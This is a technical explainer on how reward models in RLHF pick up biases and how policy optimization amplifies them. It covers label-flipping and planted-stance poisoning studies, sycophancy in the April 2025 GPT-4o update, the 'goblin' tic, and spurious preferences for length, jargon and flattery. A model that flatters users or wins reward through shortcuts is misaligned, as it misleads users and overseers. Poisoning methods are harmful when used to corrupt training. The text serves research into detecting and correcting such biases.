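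The average margin was more sensitive than accuracy. It fell by half once Wu had swapped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model, or 33% for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% of the labels swapped. The unchanged accuracy in *Best-of-Venom* is therefore less surprising, since accuracy barely changes when one label in ten is wrong.

Wu found that McNemar's test reliably detects the damage when at least 20% of labels are swapped, provided there is a clean model to compare with, but he considers such a model unavailable in ordinary practice. A developer replacing a reward model can compare the new version with the old one, though there is no guarantee that the old one was trained on clean labels.

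Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found that two policies trained this way still improved on their benchmark while learning a planted negative stance toward AI. The stance appeared in only 30% of held-out cases for one policy and 7% for the other.

### A bonus learned from honest labels

A reward model can learn to favour a word even when nobody has altered the labels. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a language model whose better answers tended to mention "AI", whatever the question, and whose worse answers tended not to. GPT-4.1, standing in for human labellers, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred answer contained the word in 41.21% of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. The proportions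 were similar, at 36.05% and 1.31%, when 20 people judged answers to 1,000 of the prompts.

Hahm and colleagues trained a reward model on these pairs and tested it for a keyword bias. For each of 1,000 new prompts, another language model wrote two answers with similar content, one of which used the word "AI" frequently. The reward model scored the "AI" version higher for 76.9% of the prompts, and the average reward was 5.84 for the "AI" version and 5.23 for the other. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 0.61 gives the "AI" version a 65% chance of being preferred, compared with 50% if the rewards were equal.

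In a separate check on pairs of this kind, the labeller, GPT-4.1, preferred the version without the word 79.4% of the time. The reward model had therefore learned to favour the word even though its training labels accurately recorded the labeller's judgements.

With this reward model, reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that mention "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%. Answer quality, as judged by GPT-4.1, also rose as the word spread, so a developer who tracked only quality would have seen steady improvement. Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-n part of the experiment with nine other biases, including promotion of Tesla and Nike, and all nine became more common. Three reward model designs meant to resist such errors still scored the "AI" version higher in 62.6% to 96.8% of the matched pairs.

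A small share of biased data can be enough to cause the shift. The researchers mixed ordinary HH-RLHF data with pairs in which only the better answer contained the word, and these pairs made up 0%, 3% or 5% of the mix. At 5%, best-of-n sampling amplified the word about as much as with the original dataset. But the researchers had built the policy in that test to link the word with quality. When they trained two ordinary policies with reward models that had learned the bias, the share of answers with the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. They say that whether the problem arises in standard training, where no one engineers it, remains an open question.

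Another result makes it harder to trace a policy's habit back to its reward model. Hahm and colleagues ran the same keyword test on four outside reward models with strong RewardBench results, including the main Skywork-Reward-V2 model. All four passed, scoring the "AI" version higher in only 12.9% to 30.3% of pairs. Yet when the researchers used these models for best-of-$n$ sampling, answers containing "AI" still became more common as $n$ grew.

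The reward models were working as intended, since the engineered policy's answers with "AI" were better than its other answers. The Skywork model gave the answers with "AI" an average reward of −6.34, compared with −37.4 for the rest. A policy can therefore learn a verbal habit from a reward model that has no bonus for it, and a keyword test will correctly detect no problem in the reward model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

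OpenAI has published accounts of two unwanted habits that spread through ChatGPT. These accounts are evidence that a company's aggregate checks can miss a shift in one attribute. They do not show that pairwise accuracy in particular failed, because neither gives a pairwise accuracy figure for any reward model.

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

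The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably made the shift worse. Memory also contributed in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

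This kind of shift doesn't require any reward model to change. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of two signals:

$$R(x,y) = w\,r_{\text{main}}(x,y) + (1-w)\,r_{\text{thumbs}}(x,y).$$

If the main signal scores a candid answer 0.4 above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.6 above the candid one, the candid answer wins by 0.4 when all the weight is on the main signal ($w = 1$). When the two signals are weighted equally ($w = 0.5$), the flattering answer wins by 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights. In such a case, a developer could measure each signal's accuracy separately before and after the update and get the same results.

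Before launch, OpenAI ran safety tests and offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. These evaluations generally looked good, including those of behaviour. In an A/B test, the small share of users who got the new version seemed to like it. One of the measures in such tests is thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that had gone into the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well.

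None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the good metrics and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

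OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily.

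In its fuller account, OpenAI promised several changes to the review process. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It would add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It would also announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Nearly all of these changes apply to a finished model, after the reward has already shaped its behavior. A sycophancy evaluation also covers just one attribute, which people already had a name for, so it would not have helped with the company's next unwanted habit.

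### Goblins in ChatGPT

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and staff began investigating its verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that a safety researcher had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. At the time this didn't look especially alarming. The company contrasts the case with bugs that show up as a falling evaluation score or a jump in a training metric.

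With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a much larger rise, concentrated in one place. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, and the one called "Nerdy" came with instructions to be playful and "unapologetically nerdy". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Everything else produced 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of mentions, so the rate per response in Nerdy was higher by a factor of

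$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78.$$

The rate counts mentions, so an answer that mentions goblins five times counts five times. The rate across all of ChatGPT was only about 2.9 times the rate outside Nerdy, so averaging hides most of the difference.

To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers that the policy wrote during reinforcement learning. For each task, the audit compared how the reward signals scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" and answers without either word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Comparing answers within a task matters because some tasks are more likely to elicit those words, and some earn higher rewards whatever the answer says.

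The 76.2% is a share of datasets, not of answers, and OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were or how large the typical difference was. The percentage could come from 16 out of 21 datasets. If the datasets were independent and each was equally likely to lean either way, 16 or more would favour the creature words about 1.3% of the time. The percentage could also come from 160 out of 210, which could hardly be chance.

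The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin". Playful answers are more likely to contain it, and the Nerdy reward was supposed to favour playful answers. Some of the difference may reflect playfulness that OpenAI wanted, much as the outside reward models in *Alignment Tampering* favoured answers with "AI" because they were better answers. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures. Comparing the rewards for the same answers with and without the creatures would have tested that more directly.

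The audit also depended on someone first noticing the word. After that, the comparison needed only stored answers and their rewards. A developer could run the same comparison before training, using answers from the current policy.

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the habit did not stay there. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without the prompt. Changes in the released product were much less even. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures from the company's comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2:

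| Personality | Change in mentions of "goblin" |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Decrease |

A rise of 3,881% means about 40 times as many mentions, while 64% means 1.6 times as many. The two sets of figures are compatible because one comes from samples taken over the course of training and the other from a comparison of two releases, each with its own mix of prompts and training data. They suggest that the spread of the habit depended heavily on the style the user had chosen. The personalities most similar to Nerdy picked up the habit most.

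OpenAI describes a second way the habit could spread. Developers often reuse a policy's answers as examples for later fine-tuning, so a word that reinforcement learning has made common can enter the next model's training data, even if the original reward no longer applies. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

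OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before anyone found the cause. It launched without a Nerdy option and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction in the prompt. PC Gamer reports that it barred the model from ever talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question.

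## How spurious correlations earn a good score

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee had to build a special policy to link the word "AI" with good answers, but ordinary preference data already contains similar links. For example, labellers often prefer answers that are long or laid out as lists, partly because careful writers produce more of them. A spurious correlation is an association between an attribute and the preference label that doesn't reflect quality. Relying on one can raise a reward model's headline accuracy on held-out pairs, because those pairs usually come from the same labellers as the training pairs.

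### How a model learns a shortcut

The crudest example is a scorer that rates answers only by their word count, with longer answers scoring higher. If labellers preferred the longer answer in 70% of the test pairs, this scorer is 70% accurate, which is about as high as reward models get on the older preference sets. Yet it misranks every pair in which labellers preferred the shorter answer.

A real reward model finds the same shortcut by minimizing its loss. Suppose it can tell nothing about two answers except which is longer, and it gives the longer one a bonus $b$. If labellers preferred the longer answer in 70% of the training pairs, the average Bradley–Terry loss is

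$$-0.7\log\sigma(b) - 0.3\log\sigma(-b).$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(b) = 0.7$, so $b = \log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. This bonus best predicts the labels, even though nobody asked for it. Its size depends on the mix of training data. If a new batch of pairs lowers the share from 70% to 60%, the best bonus falls to 0.41, and the reward for length has shifted even though no labeller has changed their mind.

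A reward model that can judge content can still use length. Suppose half of the pairs are clear, and content predicts the label 90% of the time, a margin of 2.2. The other half are close, and content predicts the label only 60% of the time, a margin of 0.4. If length is equally informative in both halves, a length bonus of 0.85 is too small to overturn a clear pair but large enough to decide every close one.

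| What the reward model uses | Longer answer is better in | Clear pairs | Close pairs | Headline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | any share of test pairs | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Content and length | 70% of test pairs | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Content and length | 50% of test pairs | 90% | 50% | 70% |

The shortcut raises accuracy by 5 points on test pairs that resemble the training pairs, and lowers it by 5 points where length is unrelated to quality. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy would therefore keep the one that uses length. Testing on a random held-out part of the preference data doesn't help, because that part contains the same association.

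### Five exaggerated attributes

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such associations in an earlier release of the Skywork preference data, and then for the resulting preferences in models trained on it. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used list formatting, that answer was labeled the better one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In the one-attribute calculation above, these shares would produce bonuses of about 0.64 and 0.18.

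The researchers tested four reward models trained on this collection, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three general-purpose language models acting as judges. They chose five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each attribute, they made counterfactual pairs for 100 questions. Each pair contained two versions of one answer that differed, as far as possible, only in that attribute. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference.

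The models favoured the version with the exaggerated attribute in more than 60% of cases. Their choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, compared with about 50% for random choice. Averaged over the five attributes, having more of an attribute correlated positively with a reward model's preference (+0.36) and weakly negatively with people's (−0.12).

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models may amplify slight imbalances in their training data. Some of this could come from how the test counts preferences. The two versions of an answer are otherwise nearly the same, so even a bonus of 0.18 could decide most pairs, and a slight lean in the labels would then look like a strong preference. The counting method doesn't explain why the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon.

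In the next experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs in which the worse answer had an exaggerated attribute. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon, while average RewardBench scores stayed essentially the same. Disagreement also rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, and the RewardBench average did not reflect those changes either. With 100 pairs per attribute, the sampling error is up to about 5 points, so only the small increases are uncertain. Retraining that increased a reward model's preference for jargon by a similar amount could presumably pass the same benchmark.

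### When people want the attribute

A numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow, and a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. A reward model's bonus for lists or length could therefore be correct, and a study that counted every such bonus as bias would exaggerate the problem.

In the human votes collected by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred the list versions about as often as the reward models did, and they disagreed with the models on only about 15% of pairs. Most of the models' preference for lists therefore looks legitimate for the kinds of question in that test. Their preference for vagueness doesn't look legitimate, because people voted against it.

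A model can choose an attribute as often as people do but in different cases. The reward models chose the sycophantic version at about the same rate as people, yet they disagreed with the majority on roughly 40% of those pairs. The language-model judges were more clearly biased, choosing the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Human votes are a weaker standard for sycophancy than for lists, because people can like being flattered and still be worse off for it. OpenAI ran into this problem when it rewarded GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings. An alternative is to test whether an attribute can make a wrong answer win on questions with a known right answer.

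*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the main 8-billion-parameter model, and one is from the team behind RewardBench 2. The fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

The test for length bias used grade-school mathematics problems, each with one wrong answer and two correct ones, one of which was padded. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the shorter correct ones 171 and the padded ones 477. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded. By this standard, a reward model can still prefer concise writing, as long as that doesn't make it choose a wrong answer over a correct one.

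All five models failed the test, but in different ways. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance at scoring the shorter correct answers above wrong ones, though it usually scored the padded correct answers above them. Several of the newer models penalized padding and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the old preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

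A simple correlation would not have shown the reversal. Across the answers in RewardBench 2, the main Skywork model's rewards still rise with length, with a rank correlation of 0.27. Longer answers can be better for other reasons, so this figure combines the reward for quality with any reward or penalty for length itself.

#### Confidence, agreement, order and style

Fein and colleagues tested for overconfidence by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. Writing $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $U$ for the added doubt, they argue that a reward model able to do the task should satisfy

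$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I).$$

Expressing doubt should lower a correct answer's score, but never below a wrong answer's, and it should raise a wrong answer's score. However, all five models scored wrong answers higher when they expressed no doubt. When the correct answer expressed doubt, accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers had the user suggest an answer in the prompt. They used only questions whose answers the reward model had ranked correctly without a suggestion, so if it then favoured the user's wrong answer, lack of knowledge couldn't explain the error.

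| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama, 8 billion | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen, 0.6 billion | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| RewardBench 2 team's model, Llama, 8 billion | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The RewardBench 2 team's model almost always scores agreement above disagreement when the user is right, but it also does so more than half the time when the user is wrong. It would rank first on a test that contained only correct suggestions. The DeBERTa model favors agreement about equally often in both cases, so its scores in this test seem to have little to do with the facts.

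Moving the correct answer to another position in a multiple-choice list also changed the results, by 2 to 28% depending on the model.

The evidence on writing style is weaker. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers and measured how typical each was of a particular language model's writing, compared with nine others. The correlation between this measure and reward averaged only about 0.1 in either direction, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. The answers also differed in quality, so part of the correlation may arise because some language models write better answers.

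The researchers then reduced some of the biases by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separated, for example, padded answers from concise ones, and subtracting it before the model computed its score. This worked for length, doubt and, in most of the models, position. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before and between 69.3% and 70.1% afterwards, depending on which bias they targeted. The method did not work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right.

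### Style against substance

Unlike most benchmarks, *RM-Bench* (October 2024) is designed to control which answer has the more attractive style. GPT-4o wrote most of the correct and incorrect answers, so the correct ones don't stand out as the better writing of a stronger model. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. The benchmark compares every correct version with every incorrect version, which makes nine comparisons per prompt.

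The benchmark calls a comparison easy if the correct answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. The table gives accuracy for three of the nearly 40 models tested.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
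| SOLAR-10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The first model had the highest average, but it did slightly worse than chance on the hard comparisons. Its accuracy on these was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. These models are two years old, but the pattern still shows how a shortcut affects a score.

BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average accuracy but opposite style biases. BTRM strongly favours elaborate answers, while SOLAR, a chat model whose word probabilities serve as its score, somewhat favours plain ones. The average hides this difference because the design includes equal numbers of easy and hard comparisons, and a style bias that raises accuracy on one kind tends to lower it on the other.

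An ordinary test set isn't balanced this way. Suppose the two answers always differ in style and the correct one is more elaborate in 70% of pairs. If the accuracies in the table carried over, BTRM would get $0.7 \times 90.7 + 0.3 \times 34.5 \approx 73.8\%$ and SOLAR would get 61.1%. BTRM would lead by nearly 13 points because it gives higher scores to elaborate formatting, although SOLAR does slightly better when easy and hard comparisons count equally.

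An example in *RM-Bench* shows that a small stylistic addition can outweigh a factual error. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" wrongly substituted for "superposition". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, tested the same explanation on six reward models based on Llama 3.1. They identified ten internal features that respond to Markdown and switched them off during scoring. Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average and easy accuracy fell by 5.1, which suggests that part of the easy score had come from the formatting. Accuracy on pairs with matching styles fell by only 1.0 point. Tulu's hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 44.2%, but its overall average rose only from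 66.5% to 68.1%. No other model's overall average moved by more than 1.2 points.

Styles other than formatting can also matter. When Sun and colleagues added small markers of politeness to the worse answers in a test set, the older Skywork model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%. Its accuracy on the original test set had not revealed this weakness.

There is limited evidence that a reward model's resistance to style predicts a better policy. *RM-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.55 between its scores and policy performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. However, the comparison uses only four reward models, and neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

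### Shortcuts inside RewardBench 2

Newer benchmarks can contain spurious correlations too. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automatic search for them. A language model reads examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false. One such program might check whether an answer has more than a certain number of list items. The system keeps a pattern only if it is associated with the label in one part of the data and again in another.

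The researchers ran this search separately on each domain of RewardBench 2. They report each association's strength as an odds ratio, where 1 means no association.

| Domain | Surface patterns associated with the label |
|---|---|
| Safety | Apologetic refusals, with an odds ratio of 161 |
| Focus | Mostly length and formatting, in the worse answers |
| Ties | Length, with an odds ratio of 2.0 |
| Math | An opening that sounds like a lesson |
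| Factuality | Markdown headers |
| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates |

The Safety result is the largest and the hardest to call spurious. The correct response in that domain is supposed to be a refusal, and refusals often contain apologies. A reward model could therefore get those cases right by rewarding the apology, without detecting what makes the request dangerous, and it would score the same on the benchmark as a model that did detect it.

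The search found no shortcuts in precise instruction following, which is also the domain where the main Skywork-V2 model scores lowest. The lack of shortcuts may be one reason for the low score, but the task could also be harder. Ravuru and Srivastava add that their programs may have been unable to express any patterns that exist there.

These results describe the benchmark, since the researchers did not test whether any reward model uses the patterns. Their experiments with other text classifiers show that a model may not use a pattern even when it is strongly associated with the label, so the model itself has to be tested. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, had no confirmed effect on either of the two models they examined. In two collections of film reviews, they tested 13 patterns strongly associated with the label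 and found that the model depended on none of them.

### Preferences that come from the pretrained model

Balancing the preference data would still leave some biases, because a reward model keeps part of what its base language model learned in pretraining.

To look for these leftovers, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten leading reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the unit in which a language model reads text, usually a word or part of one. Models based on Google's Gemma have about 256,000 tokens, and those based on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest.

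The reward models also tended to give common words higher scores. After Christian and colleagues accounted for how positive or negative each word was, this effect was significant in eight of the ten models for the question about the worst thing ever, but in only two for the question about the best. They suspect that the reward models inherit this tendency from the pretrained model, which has learned to assign common words a higher probability.

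One of the paper's more troubling findings is that reward models gave very low scores to words for some minority groups, even though the question was about the greatest thing ever. In a related test with more than 7,000 items, volunteers on a ranking website placed "Black people" at about 200th, while the average rank across the reward models was 6,591st. The volunteers are not a representative sample, but the gap is enormous. According to the paper, the probable cause is that such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training examples. If so, the mechanism that leads reward models to favor longer responses also leads them to penalize these words.

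In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced the difference between "love" and "freedom" to the language models from which the reward models were built. They put 54 questions about the best or worst things to ten reward models and compared the scores of two groups of words from a psychological word list. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "capability", concern individual goals, and "communion" words, such as "friends" and "love", concern relationships. On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The original Llama and Gemma language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, before any preference training.

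The researchers also trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. In other runs, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the gap. Models from a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A striking gap remained in another team's reward models after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team had used a training method designed to preserve abilities of the original language model.

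The experiments show that a developer can change a reward model's values by replacing the underlying language model, without changing the labels. Benchmark accuracy is unlikely to reveal such a change, because few test pairs compare "freedom" with "love", and any that did would have no agreed right answer. However, the experiments cover only a few values, and they use one-word answers to grand questions, which are very different from what a policy normally writes.

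## How policy optimization enlarges a small bonus

A reward model that overrates jargon does no harm until a developer uses its scores to train a policy or pick answers. Optimization can then turn a small bonus for jargon into a large change in behaviour. A short formula gives the size of that change for an idealized training run.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Policy training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. For a single prompt, the objective is

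$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

To find the policy that maximizes it, multiply each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1 again:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

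Solving this equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Now add a bonus $b$ to every answer that has some attribute. The probability of each of these answers gains an extra factor of $e^{b/\beta}$ before the division by $Z$. Since $Z$ divides every probability equally, it cancels out of the odds, which are the share of answers with the attribute divided by the share without it. Suppose the attribute starts in a share $p$ of answers, and the rest of the reward doesn't depend on it. Its share $p^*$ at the optimum then satisfies

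$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{b/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $b = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the odds rise by a factor of $e^4 \approx 55$. An attribute in 5% of answers ends up in 74%, and one in 0.1% of answers ends up in 5%. If the developer lowers $\beta$ to 0.2, the factor becomes $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, and even the attribute that began in 0.1% of answers reaches 96%.

| Starting share | $b/\beta = 1$ | $b/\beta = 2$ | $b/\beta = 4$ | $b/\beta = 6$ | $b/\beta = 10$ |
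|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 28.8% | 95.7% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 35.5% | 80.3% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 28.0% | 74.2% | 95.5% | 99.9% |

Only the ratio of $b$ to $\beta$ matters, so a bonus that looks negligible when comparing two answers can still dominate training. The Tavrell bonus was 0.3, which gives an answer a 57% chance of being preferred to an equally good one. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Malik and colleagues used in most of their training runs, the ratio is 6. If 5% of the answers to shopping prompts named Tavrell at the start, 95.5% would do so at the optimum. Doubling every score a reward model gives would also double $b$, and therefore the ratio, without changing the model's accuracy.

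A developer comparing two trained policies does not need the assumption about the rest of the reward. Suppose one policy is trained on the old reward model and the other on the new one, from the same start and with the same $\beta$. At the optimum, the odds of the attribute are exactly $e^{b/\beta}$ times as high in the new policy, whatever else the two models reward. This requires only that the bonus be the same size for every answer with the attribute.

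A developer who tracks the KL divergence during training would probably not notice the shift. Increasing an attribute's frequency from 5% of answers to all of them adds at most $\log(1/0.05) \approx 3.0$ nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) if nothing else about the answers changes. Developers usually average the divergence over all prompts, so a shift that affects 1% of prompts adds at most 0.03 nats to the average.

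### When answers with the attribute differ in other ways

Answers that mention a brand may also be longer, better or worse than the rest. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive what happens in this more general case. The odds of the attribute change by the ratio

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{attribute}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{no attribute}\big]},$$

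where both averages are over the starting policy's answers to the prompt. Under a strong penalty, this ratio is above 1 roughly when answers with the attribute have the higher average reward. Under a weak penalty, the few answers with the highest rewards dominate both averages, and the direction of the change can reverse.

For example, suppose every answer without the attribute scores 1. Nine in ten answers with it score 0 and one in ten scores 3, for an average of 0.3. If the attribute starts in 5% of answers, its share falls to 4.1% with $\beta = 2$ but rises to 22.7% with $\beta = 0.5$. A developer who compared average rewards would conclude that training discourages the attribute, which is wrong for $\beta = 0.5$.

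Shapira and colleagues also checked whether the gap in average reward predicts the direction in practice. For each factual question in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models then scored all 128. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

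The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and ran best-of-n sampling with a different language model. As $n$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so a developer who looked only at the overall tendency would miss the prompts where optimization increases sycophancy.

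The same algebra gives a correction that subtracts $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio from the reward of every agreeing answer whenever the ratio is above 1. For a uniform bonus with no other differences, this subtracts $b$. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the correction in training. It also requires a reliable detector for the attribute, so it can't help with a bonus that nobody has identified.

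### The ceiling in best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling has a limit that the KL optimum lacks, because it can only pick from the $n$ answers the policy has drawn. Suppose each answer has the attribute with probability $q$, independently of the others, and the bonus is so large that any answer with the attribute beats any answer without it. The selected answer then lacks the attribute only if all $n$ candidates do, so the attribute's share is

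$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

| Share before selection | $n = 4$ | $n = 16$ | $n = 64$ | $n = 1{,}280$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 72.2% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 47.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 56.0% | 96.2% | over 99.9% |

No bonus, however large, can push the share above these values. A smaller bonus raises the share less, but if the candidates' scores are otherwise close, as they were for the three sound answers about kettles, even a bonus of 0.3 can bring the share near its maximum.

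The limit is much weaker if a developer trains the policy on the selected answers and repeats the process. With $n = 32$ and a policy that copies the selected answers perfectly, an attribute could go from 0.1% of answers to 3.2% in the first round, 64% in the second and nearly 100% in the third. This compounding may help explain why the planted names in Baumgärtner and colleagues' three-round experiment spread so far.

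Both formulas multiply or select what is already there. If the policy never names Tavrell, the share stays at zero under either method.

### Why real training stops short or goes further

The optimum describes a policy that can represent any distribution over answers and is trained until the objective stops improving. Real runs are shorter, and they estimate the reward from a limited number of samples. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee et al., 2025) describes how Nvidia trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the stage that uses a reward model, the policy writes 8 answers to each prompt, and the algorithm compares them with one another. A group of answers therefore gives information about an attribute's bonus only if at least one answer has the attribute. This is true of 34% of groups when 5% of answers have the attribute, and of 0.8% of groups when 0.1% of answers have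 it.

The Tavrell bonus would rarely apply in such a run. If the batch size of 128 refers to prompts and 1% of them are about shopping, each step includes about ten answers to shopping prompts, and an average of 0.5 of those answers name Tavrell. Over the roughly 800 steps of the run, about 400 answers would name Tavrell, even if their share never rises. Whether that is enough for the model to learn the habit depends on the learning rate and on how heavily each answer is weighted.

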